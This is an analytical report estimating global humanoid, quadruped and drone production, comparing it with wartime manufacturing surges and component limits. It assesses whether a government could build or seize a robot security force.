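How each count defines a humanoid probably matters more. Unitree announced in August that it had built about 18,000 humanoids to date, counting only machines with two legs, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Other counts seem broader. Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint both rank Galbot third, and one of Galbot's main industrial models has two arms on a wheeled base. A count of every machine with a head and arms would include Hangzhou's traffic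 robots.

The counts also differ on how many robots the smaller companies ship. IDC's figure for companies other than AgiBot and Unitree is about twice Counterpoint's. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If the total of 40,000 is right, the smaller companies shipped at least 23,000 robots in six months, or about 170 each. That is possible if many of them sell small, cheap models, but it is far more than any of the three research firms found.

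Counterpoint's numbers best match what AgiBot has said about its own production. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. It made over 5,000 in 2025, and the whole world made fewer than 2,000 in 2024, so AgiBot must have built roughly 13,000 to 15,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Counterpoint's shipment figures for those months add up to about 14,300. This check is only partial, because Counterpoint may have got its numbers from AgiBot, and it doesn't cover the small companies. Still, roughly 22,000 to 25,000 looks more plausible for the first half than 40,000, and the industry bodies also have reason to prefer a high figure.

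The counts agree more closely on who makes the robots. The Committee of 100 and Smart Analytics Global both put Chinese companies' share of world shipments at 97%, and IDC puts it at 95%. The 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) is the share that Chinese customers bought, so it doesn't contradict these figures. If Chinese companies made 95–97% of the total, the rest of the world shipped about 600 to 1,250 humanoids in six months. American companies made most of the non-Chinese output in 2025, with Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla shipping between 150 and 500 each. The top five makers in Counterpoint's count are all Chinese, so a Russian government that wanted humanoids soon would probably have to import them.

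Humanoid robot shipments rose again in the third quarter, to more than 16,000, bringing the total for the first nine months to more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported by the Russian news site Infox.ru (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. Smart Analytics Global expected 60,000. In the middle of the year, the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Chloe Liao (2026) in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates*.

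A total of 54,000 would be 3.4 times the 16,000 that Counterpoint and Epoch AI both give for 2025. That growth rate means doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than the earlier trend.

### How many of them could do security work

Most humanoids don't yet do a job that a company would otherwise pay a person for. Interact Analysis found that only about 10% of those made in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investors or supply-chain partners. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and collecting training data still accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. IDC puts the share going to labs, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres at 69%, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

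Smart Analytics Global appears to say the opposite, that more than 70% of humanoids went to industrial and commercial uses. The difference may be mostly in the labels. For example, AgiBot's small X2 robots are popular in China's rental market for shows and events, according to Yang Liang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, and a robot rented to dance could be counted as either "entertainment" or "commercial".

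More practical uses in shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the third-quarter growth. AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year, and Galbot's robots now work regularly in pharmacies. Most projects in factories and warehouses are still trials.

The table roughly estimates how many machines made each year have bodies that could be of some use to a security force, assuming someone supplies the software. It uses 2025 output, except for humanoids, for which it uses a 2026 figure of 54,000.

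| Machine | Share that might be usable | Machines per year | Work they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Half | 8 million | Watching, or attacking if armed |
| Wheeled robots | 1% | 330,000 | Patrolling flat ground, carrying loads |
| Quadrupeds | A third | 27,000 | Patrolling rough ground and stairs |
| Humanoids | 18–37% | 10,000–20,000 | Guarding doors, directing traffic, perhaps handling people |
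| Robotic arms | None | 0 | Building other machines |

The shares of drones and quadrupeds counted here are guesses. We count half of all drones, to leave out toys, crop sprayers and single-use attack drones, and a third of quadrupeds, because many are cheap models too small or fragile for daily patrols.

For wheeled robots, the share has at least an upper limit. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), cites a forecast that shipments of mobile robots, a category that includes warehouse robots, will reach 2.8 million in 2030. Even that would be less than 9% of the wheeled robots made in 2025. Many warehouse robots are also low, flat carriers that need smooth floors, so 1% seems reasonable, though the true share could be several times higher or lower.

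For humanoids, the low estimate includes only the 13% that went to manufacturing and the 5% that went to logistics in Counterpoint's count, because those robots have to lift and carry things. The high estimate adds the 19% that guide visitors or work in shops, because that work is similar to giving directions at a junction. Both estimates could be too high or too low, since some research robots are large and strong and some guide robots are small. Unitree's best-selling G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs around 35 kilograms, so it could hardly restrain an adult.

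The machines that might be able to handle a suspect are therefore also the rarest. At the current rate of 10,000 a year, China would need 370 years to build one for each of its 3.7 million police and paramilitary employees, though output will not stay flat for nearly that long.

### Machines already in use

A government could also use machines made in earlier years. Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 humanoids for 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) and the 38,000 from the first nine months of 2026 add up to 54,000. Production before 2025 adds at most a few thousand. Customers in China received about 75% of the 2025 robots and about 78% of those shipped in the first half of 2026. If the 78% share held through September, China has roughly 42,000, minus any that have broken or gone into storage.

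For the other types, total past output gives an upper limit on how many still work. If quadruped production had always doubled every ten months, factories would have made about 140,000 by the end of 2025. The same method gives 38 million drones for 2023 to 2025 and 115 million wheeled robots for 2021 to 2025. The actual numbers must be lower, especially for drones, because the war in Ukraine destroys millions of them a year. Robotic arms last longer, and about 4.7 million were in use in factories in 2024.

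The number of drones and vacuum cleaners in use is probably several times annual output. The humanoid industry is so new that the number in use is only slightly larger than a year's output. A ruler who seized every humanoid in the world would gain about as many as factories now make in a year.

### Could a state take over civilian robots?

Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy equipped with advanced AI. They consider criminals, terrorists and hostile states that hijack other people's machines, and leave out countries that build their own robots for war. But a similar argument applies to a government acting at home, which might not need to hack anything because it could order the manufacturers to send out the update, or confiscate the robots.

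China is in the best position to replace its police and army with robots, because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids and Chinese customers buy most of them. An American government would have a harder time, since a foreign manufacturer might control the robots' software updates. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese companies dominate the American market, China could use the robots there for spying and sabotage.

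However, a software update cannot change a robot's body. Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised designs partly because a hacked robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A state might find robot vacuums with cameras more useful for watching people in their homes than as guards.

Many robots also have too little onboard computing power to run a large AI model. The state could run the model in a data centre and steer the robots over the mobile network, but then they would fail wherever they lost the connection. Each manufacturer's robots would probably need a different version of the software, and China has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots.

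Endurance is another problem. At a conference in Stuttgart in September 2026, a Siemens manager said that prototype humanoids run for two to four hours, while factories need them to work 8- to 12-hour shifts. Renault and the appliance maker Arçelik-LG reported that the motors overheat after two or three hours, according to Humanoid.guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026). With equally long breaks to cool down and recharge, a robot is available at most 50% of the time.

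If 37% of China's 42,000 humanoids have suitable bodies, it has about 15,500 usable robots. At 50% availability, fewer than 8,000 of them could work at once, or one for every 180,000 inhabitants. China's internal security forces can keep about 740,000 posts filled around the clock. The robots could fill only about 1% of those posts, even if each could do everything an officer does.

Eight thousand humanoids is still more than the 3,000 or so soldiers in a few battalions, so China may already have enough, in number alone, for the small force that a coup needs. But they are scattered across laboratories, theme parks and shops, and their owners could switch them off. Someone would have to collect them, arm them and test them together before they could act as a force. That would take many people and be hard to keep secret.

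## How fast output rose in past emergencies

The build-time formula depends on both present output and the doubling time, T. Today's trends may be a poor guide to T, because a government that urgently wanted robots would spend far more on them than anyone does now. Past emergencies provide some evidence of how fast factories can respond. In the fastest wartime surges, output doubled every five to nine months, though a new plant could take two years to produce much.

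### Judging robots by past surges

A family planning a new kitchen can predict how long it will take by adding up the time for each job, or by asking ten neighbours how long theirs took. The neighbours' kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The neighbours' answers include delays the family might not have thought of, but ten other neighbours might give a different answer.

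Denain and Rivière apply this method to robots. They looked for complex goods that went through a demand shock (a sudden, large and lasting rise in demand) and compared the growth in annual output before and after it. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
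| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

The last column gives the doubling time, which is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the multiplier. American fighter production, for example, doubled about every three years before the war and every eight months after it began. Shell production went from no growth to doubling every 16 months.

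In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied output's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out synthetic rubber, at 4.65, and attack drones, at about 1.2. They apply the same range to today's robot trends, which would make output of drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms double every 10 to 16 months, and output of quadrupeds every 5 to 8 months.

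The estimate that quadruped output could double every 5 to 8 months seems optimistic. That would mean growing 2.8- to 5.3-fold a year. The low end matches the fastest growth in American fighter output, and the high end is faster than anything in the table. Quadruped output already grows about 2.3-fold a year, though, which is faster than output of Soviet tanks or Western shells grew after their shocks.

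### Aircraft from a car maker

American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output doubled about every nine months over those five years, and fighter output alone grew at close to the same rate.

This growth began before the United States entered the war. Britain and France ordered thousands of American planes from 1938 onwards, and according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, their money brought the peak of production forward by as much as a year. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller factories grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million at the start of 1941.

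Even so, the American government's own programme stalled almost at once. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. In June Congress cut the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. In the 100 days to 20 August the government ordered only 343 combat aircraft. The companies also feared that a short emergency would leave them with expensive, useless factories, so they wanted to write off new plants against tax over five years instead of 16 to 20. Congress met most of their demands in October. The government eventually paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and converting the factories.

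The best-known new plant was Ford's at Willow Run, near Detroit. In early 1941 the Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited the company that made the B-24 bomber, was appalled by its slow methods and sketched an assembly line that night, according to Jalopnik's *Ford Once Made A Mile-Long Factory To Build Bombers*. The Army gave Ford a contract in February. Sorensen's team divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from the museum The Henry Ford.

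Ford promised to build a B-24 bomber every hour, but it completed 56 in all of 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Critics nicknamed the Willow Run plant "Will it Run". Ford's methods needed a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24, and each change required slow, expensive work on the assembly line. Ford's engineers also had to redraw the aircraft because the existing drawings were incomplete and left skilled workers to fill the gaps. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on wartime waste, visited the plant and, according to The Henry Ford, did not accept the design changes as an excuse for the lack of finished bombers.

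Aircraft makers dealt with such changes by freezing the design, finishing planes with known flaws and sending them to separate "modification centers" for repair, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Production figures therefore overstate how many planes were ready to fight when they left the factory.

Willow Run eventually came close to its promised output. The Henry Ford's *B-24 Liberator Assembly Line at Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives a rate of 650 bombers a month by the end of 1944, or nearly one an hour around the clock. That was probably a peak or the plant's capacity, because the commission's total of 5,476 for 1944–45 averages only about 300 a month if production stopped in mid-1945. If output rose from 37 to 300 a month in a year and a half, it doubled every six months.

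Production at the Willow Run plant was slow to start and then grew very fast. William Knudsen, the General Motors president who helped run the mobilisation, had expected that getting the tools in place would take 18 months and reaching peak output another 18, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Getting the tools in place at Willow Run took nearly two years.

The build-time formula leaves out this delay by assuming that output grows from the first day. In the earlier example, a fleet of two million takes 3.9 years to build if output starts at 100,000 a year and doubles every year. If output stays flat for two years before it starts to double, the fleet takes almost six years.

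### Ukraine's drone workshops

Ukraine's wartime drone production began without large plants. The army was short of drones early in the full-scale war, so volunteers raised money and many people assembled drones in makeshift home workshops, according to *Game of drones* (2025) by the Polish research centre OSW. The number of new companies registered in the aircraft industry, nearly all of them drone companies, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024.

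Ukrainian companies produced 1,200 drones in 2022 and 1.7 million in 2024, according to official data (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022*, 2025), though OSW gives a higher figure for 2024. The Defence Ministry puts 2025 output at a little over 4 million (Wall, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, 2026). For 2026, independent analysts expect 5–6 million, according to TechRadar, while President Zelensky claimed in July that Ukraine produces 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

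| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | – |
| 2023 | 415,000 | About 350-fold |
| 2024 | 1.7–2.2 million | 4- to 5-fold |
| 2025 | A little over 4 million | About 2-fold |
| 2026 | 5–10 million | 1.25- to 2.5-fold |

The 350-fold jump comes mostly from the tiny starting number. The official data leave out drones that charities and military units ordered themselves, which were a large part of the supply in 2022. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts that year's output of FPV attack drones alone at 3,000 to 5,000. The industry's sales grew much more slowly than the number of drones. According to OSW, sales rose from 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022 to 42.9 billion in 2024, doubling about every 15 months. Manufacturers had also switched to much cheaper models.

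For 2026 the higher estimates look more likely. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8–9 million FPV drones alone (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026). Deliveries to the Defence Ministry's procurement agency are roughly consistent with this. By October they were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). The agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025 (Hubina, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025), so the same growth over a full year would bring the number to about 9 million. But production may have grown less than deliveries, because the agency may be buying a larger share of the drones.

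A lack of money seems to have limited Ukraine's output more than a lack of factories did. According to Janes, Zelensky said in June 2025 that the country had the capacity to make about eight million uncrewed machines a year but could not afford to. It made about half that many drones in 2025.

Almost 89% of Ukraine's drone makers depend on Chinese components, according to Just Security. Much of the country's four-year surge in drone output was therefore in final assembly, using motors, batteries and electronics that China already made in huge numbers.

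Ukraine's output of FPV drones rose from a few thousand in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, much faster than the 1.32-fold a year that the table gives for attack drones. The table's rate is close to the 1.29-fold a year that Denain and Rivière's doubling time implies for drones of every kind, so the row may describe the whole drone market, of which attack drones were at first a small part.

Ground robots are a closer match for a police fleet. Ukraine made two in 2022, 200 in 2023 and 3,000 in 2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine. If the country meets its goal of 50,000 for 2026, output will have grown about fourfold a year since 2024, though many of that year's deliveries were late.

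Russia has also expanded drone production quickly. Ukraine's General Staff says that Russia planned to make over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than in 2025. At that rate, output would double roughly every 16 months, even though Russia's car industry is small.

### Replicator, which missed its target

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of fairly cheap autonomous machines within two years, mainly to deter China. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The exact number is secret (The Washington Times, 2025).

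Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator as deputy defence secretary, and the speechwriter Aaron Sherman give a more favourable account in *Move Fast and Scale*. They quote a former official who said that by June 2025 the military had received hundreds of machines and had thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman left office in January 2025 and say they don't know whether the programme met its goal on time, but they think it may have met it since.

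They blame Congress for much of the difficulty. The programme was supposed to cost about $1 billion over two years, but Congress passed the first year's defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for the second. The United States also had few makers of cheap drones, because Chinese competition had crowded American firms out of the market. Responsible Statecraft cites reports of technical glitches and trouble getting the systems to work together.

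Replicator shows how slowly a rich country can move when it isn't at war, though the comparison with Ukraine is imperfect. If "thousands" meant 3,000 machines, they would have cost about $330,000 each, while a Ukrainian FPV drone costs $300 to $400. The Pentagon was buying larger machines with longer ranges, and by Hicks's estimate the programme took only about 0.5% of the defence budget.

The same department had earlier moved quickly to deploy tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, known as MRAPs, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Hicks and Sherman explain that the MRAP used proven technology and had strong support from the defence secretary and an almost unlimited budget. Replicator also had high-level support, but it had much less money and was trying to combine newer technologies.

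### Would robots have the same advantages?

A fixed design, existing suppliers, a guaranteed buyer and spare labour helped the successful surges, though not every surge had all four. Makers of security robots would have some of these advantages, especially in China.

Ukraine increased drone output quickly without settling on a fixed design. Its drone forces fly more than 250 models, and some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive. They can do this because people can assemble small drones by hand. A humanoid is more like a car, so a factory would need to settle on one design, and no one yet knows which design can handcuff a struggling suspect. A ruler who froze the design too early might get a million robots that can't do the job. Software updates could fix some of the flaws, which wasn't possible with bombers. Quadrupeds are a safer choice, since customers already use them for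 security and inspection.

China also has the best suppliers. Its factories already make motors, cameras and batteries in enormous numbers, although the precision reducers used in robot joints are much scarcer. The United States and Russia could assemble robots from Chinese parts, as Ukraine does with drones, but China could restrict the supply. OSW thinks China is unlikely to cut off Ukraine's drone makers completely, partly because the parts can come through third countries such as Poland. China might be stricter with parts for an American robot army.

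Any of the three governments could promise to buy robots, but a police fleet is a one-off order followed by smaller yearly orders for replacements. Manufacturers might worry about being left with idle factories, as American aircraft makers did in 1940, and ask the state to pay for the plants. If ordinary businesses wanted the same robots, manufacturers would have a reason to build the factories anyway, and the state could buy or seize part of the output.

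Labour may be easier to find than it was during the Second World War, when the army was drafting young men and about a third of Willow Run's assembly workers were women. In peacetime, a ruler could hire people from car and electronics factories. Engineers are harder to replace. Just Security mentions one large defence company in Kyiv with more than 700 unfilled technical jobs. Workers in Detroit and Kyiv had good reason to want their side to win, but workers who knew that the robots would police their own families might be less keen to build them. They could strike or sabotage the robots while the ruler still depended on human police.

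### Why a list of successes is misleading

Output rose sharply in all six of Denain and Rivière's cases. Failed attempts, where a government called for a surge and output barely moved, would have left little to put in the table. McGrath's average troop density has the same selection bias. Governments also tend to choose products that they think industry can make, so even a list of wartime efforts that included failures would be weak evidence about a machine that still needs a technical breakthrough.

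Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A robot that could do most manual work would be worth far more than a tank or a shell, so companies might invest much more and solve problems faster. But wartime governments can redirect whole industries, which is rarely possible in peacetime.

Leaving out failures could matter a great deal for drones but very little for quadrupeds. The median case in the table raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of about 1.7. Adding four failures in which growth didn't change would lower the median to about 1.3. Four is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the failures, and Replicator's growth rate is secret. With that lower median, drone output would double every 16 months after a demand shock instead of every 10. The doubling time for quadrupeds would rise only from about six months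 to seven or eight, because their output is already growing fast.

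## Engineering and economic estimates of how fast robot output could grow

Past surges in tank, bomber and drone production show how fast factories raised output, but not which parts would run short if they tried to make millions of robots. Several researchers have estimated robot output directly, and their figures for the next few years range from 1.5 million to 840 million humanoids a year. The highest estimate starts from the weight of the world's cars, and the lowest from a count of factories and gearboxes. The count is the more convincing method, and it suggests that industry could plausibly make 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027. Robots that build other robots could later raise output much further, but a government could probably finish a fleet of a few million before that made much difference.

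### An estimate from the weight of cars

Car companies switched to planes and tanks during the Second World War, and they might one day switch to robots. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2025 how many they could make, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for factories that convert imperfectly. Todd rounds the result up to a billion robots a year and thinks the industry might reach that output in under five years. If car factories don't convert, Todd expects it to take much longer. If output doubled every year, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years, or about 14 starting from 2026 output of about 54,000.

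Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied with what he called wild guesses. He suggested that if governments treated humanoids as the key to winning a world war, annual output might grow about tenfold a year at first and reach a billion robots in five years. With superintelligent AI running the factories, it might reach a billion in only about one year. Todd broadly agreed, but noted that wartime factories never kept up tenfold growth for five years. American warplane output rose about 105-fold between 1939 and 1944. If humanoid output grew at the same rate from 54,000 in 2026, it would be about 5.6 million in 2031.

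### Is weight the right measure?

Todd's calculation assumes that a factory that can make a tonne of car can make half a tonne of robot. But robots have many more joints per kilogram than cars, and the presses and paint shops in a car plant don't make the actuators (motors with their gearing) that move them. Actuators account for 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The Robot Report writes that the American robot maker Figure says its suppliers could provide 3 million actuators for 100,000 robots, or 30 each. At 30 per robot, Todd's 840 million robots would need 25 billion actuators a year.

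Tesla began testing the idea in May 2026, when it stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, and started converting the line to make its humanoid robot, Optimus. The old line could make 100,000 cars a year, according to Digital Today, and Tesla designed the new one to make a million robots a year. That is ten robots per car, close to Todd's estimate of 9.4.

The million is still only a target. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla built several hundred robots a week in August and hoped to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even 1,000 a week is only about half the rate at which the line could once make cars. Lambert, citing a report in The Information, blames fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers whose quality slips at high volume. The current robots aren't the version Tesla plans to sell. Tesla's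 chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that the full rate was probably "a year, maybe longer" away (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). His earlier targets are a reason for caution, since Electrek recalls one of 10,000 robots in 2025, a year in which Tesla shipped 500 at most.

Comparing factories by floor space gives a much lower ratio of robots to cars. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. A converted plant would then make roughly one robot for each car it used to make, instead of ten. If we keep Todd's 50%, the world's car factories could make about 40 million robots a year, not 840 million.

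The floor-space figure is also uncertain. It comes from Agility Robotics' plant in Oregon, which makes 150–500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière reduced that target to 6,000. The higher ratio therefore depends on Tesla's target, and the lower one on this reduced target for Agility. The Fremont line should show which ratio is more accurate, perhaps by 2028.

A large advantage of converting car factories is that their suppliers could switch to robot parts too. Yole Group's *Automotive lessons for humanoids* points out that these suppliers already make gears, bearings and power electronics in large volumes and know how to keep quality consistent. Retooling them could matter more than retooling the final assembly lines.

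### How long new factories take

Output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that such a project takes 6–9 months in China when money is not a constraint, although 10–12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant there takes 6–10 months. For example, Ford switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in 8–10 months.

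Tesla's experience at Fremont suggests that a factory can be converted quickly but still take much longer to reach full output. Tesla planned to replace the line in four months, and it had installed most of the equipment by October. If Musk's estimate is right, the line will reach full output at least 17 months after the last car was built.

Tesla is also building a robot plant from scratch in Texas. Construction began at the end of March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026). That is fast for a Western project, but Tesla still has to install and test the machinery, which is the slow part.

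Tesla eventually wants the Texas plant to make 10 million robots a year. Based on Denain and Rivière's floor-space figure, that output would require 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's existing Texas car plant. They estimate that building the factories would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. China, the United States and perhaps even Russia could find that many workers.

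A factory's output can grow very fast at first. The robot maker Figure says it went from building one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. But it started from almost nothing, and one robot an hour around the clock is still fewer than 9,000 a year.

### The gearbox limit

A motor spins fast but with little force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs. The table's numbers per robot for strain wave gears and for quadrupeds are calculated from Denain and Rivière's totals.

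| Reducer | World output per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids possible per year | Per quadruped | Quadrupeds possible per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 | 4 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal (often elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 | 0 | No limit |
| Strain wave (wrists and fingers) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million | 8 | 1.5 million |

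Today's supply of reducers is enough to make at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they were used for nothing else. That is about nine times the humanoid output expected for 2026. If output keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach this limit in 2028.

Humanoids and quadrupeds also compete for the same planetary reducers. A government that wanted both could get 250,000 humanoids and 375,000 quadrupeds a year, but not 500,000 humanoids and 750,000 quadrupeds.

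Better hands would lower the limit. The calculation assumes a robot without very dexterous hands, and Denain and Rivière say hands as complex as those of Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot. If the extra reducers were all strain wave gears, each robot would need 56 of them, and today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Denain and Rivière think it is unclear how much this would slow production, since warehouse work doesn't require such complex hands and clever software can sometimes make up for simple grippers. Police work may require better hands than warehouse work, since a simple gripper could probably hold a door or carry a shield but would struggle with handcuffs.

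But reducers need micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision of computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese companies that accept low profits are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output of reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and they think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

Other parts would then become scarce. Today's output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. There are enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making 5–10 million humanoids a year would take four to eight times as many torque sensors as the world makes now. These limits may be too low, since public data on such parts are poor. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are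 plentiful enough not to limit production.

### What the world could make by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and estimate how many robots a year the world could be making at the end of 2030.

| Machine | Clearly achievable | Plausible, but harder | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
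| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The central estimate for quadrupeds is 8–15 million. Drone output could grow fastest, because people can assemble drones without purpose-built factories and because the part most likely to run short, the propeller, is easy to make.

Denain and Rivière got 10–30 million humanoids a year when they applied past growth rates to the same scenario. The parts-based figure is lower mainly because building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast growth instead of three.

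The scenario assumes the world will already be making about 200,000 humanoids a year when demand jumps, which still looks about right. Makers shipped about 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 64,000. If output doubled every nine months from then on, it would reach about 220,000 a year by the end of 2027.

Humanoid and quadruped production probably can't both reach the top of their ranges. Making 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would take 120 million planetary reducers, 40 times today's output, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow at most 30-fold. Five million humanoids and eight million quadrupeds would take about 21 times today's output, which is within that limit.

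All these totals are for the whole world and all buyers, so any one government would get only part of them.

### Magnets

Denain and Rivière's published tables of humanoid and quadruped parts leave out the rare-earth magnets inside the motors. A humanoid needs up to 4.5 kg of these magnets, and China makes more than 90% of the world's supply, according to *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets* (Mark, 2026). The article promotes investment in rare earths, so its 4.5 kg figure may be too high.

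Building 10 million humanoids a year, with 4.5 kg of magnets in each, would take 45,000 tonnes of magnets. That is about 18% of annual world output, which is roughly 250,000 tonnes, a round industry figure. This demand would raise prices but wouldn't stop production. CRU Group's *Robots can widen the projected rare earth supply deficit* (2026) already forecasts that humanoids will worsen a coming shortage. Todd's 840 million robots would need 3.8 million tonnes, or 15 times what the world makes in a year.

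For the United States, the politics of magnet supply is a bigger problem than the quantity available. China began to require export licences for magnets in 2025, which disrupted work on Optimus. It has suspended some controls until January 2027, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026). In July 2026 it threatened to retaliate against an American ban on Chinese robots, and it could do so by restricting rare earth exports (Stan, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, 2026).

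China went further on 30 November 2026, announcing that exporters would need licences from 29 December for high-performance legged robots, their software and integrated joints, according to Mills (2026), in *Legged Robot Exports Restricted by China in New Controls*. An integrated joint usually contains both the motor and the reducer, the two parts American companies would find hardest to replace. Exports to Russia would need the same licences, though China might grant them more readily.

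### Memory and processors

Memory chips are already scarce because AI data centres buy so many. The chipmaker SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*.

The memory shortage has already changed the design of one humanoid, Tesla's Optimus. In October 2026 Musk said Tesla would cut the memory on AI6, a future Optimus chip, from 216 to 144 gigabytes to save money and get enough memory for mass production. That is still 9 to 12 times as much as a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone has (Park 2026, *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'*). Musk expects little loss of performance, but no one can test this until the robots exist. The memory maker Micron says that other robots could each need over 200 gigabytes by 2030 (TechRadar, *'Robots could need 200GB+ of DRAM'*).

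Ten million robots with 144 gigabytes of memory each would use as much as 90–120 million top-end phones. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, most with less memory, so a government willing to pay could probably get enough. Eight hundred and forty million robots would need the memory of 7.6–10 billion top-end phones, which is far more than a government could get.

Chip companies don't seem to be preparing for millions of such robots. Counterpoint, quoted by Park, forecasts that humanoids' demand for memory will grow from 8,300 terabits in 2026 to 172,000 in 2030. The 2030 figure is enough for only 150,000 robots with 144 gigabytes each, or 1.1 million with about 19 gigabytes, the average that the forecast implies for 2026. Memory makers would therefore be unprepared for a sudden order for millions of robots, and new chip factories take years to build.

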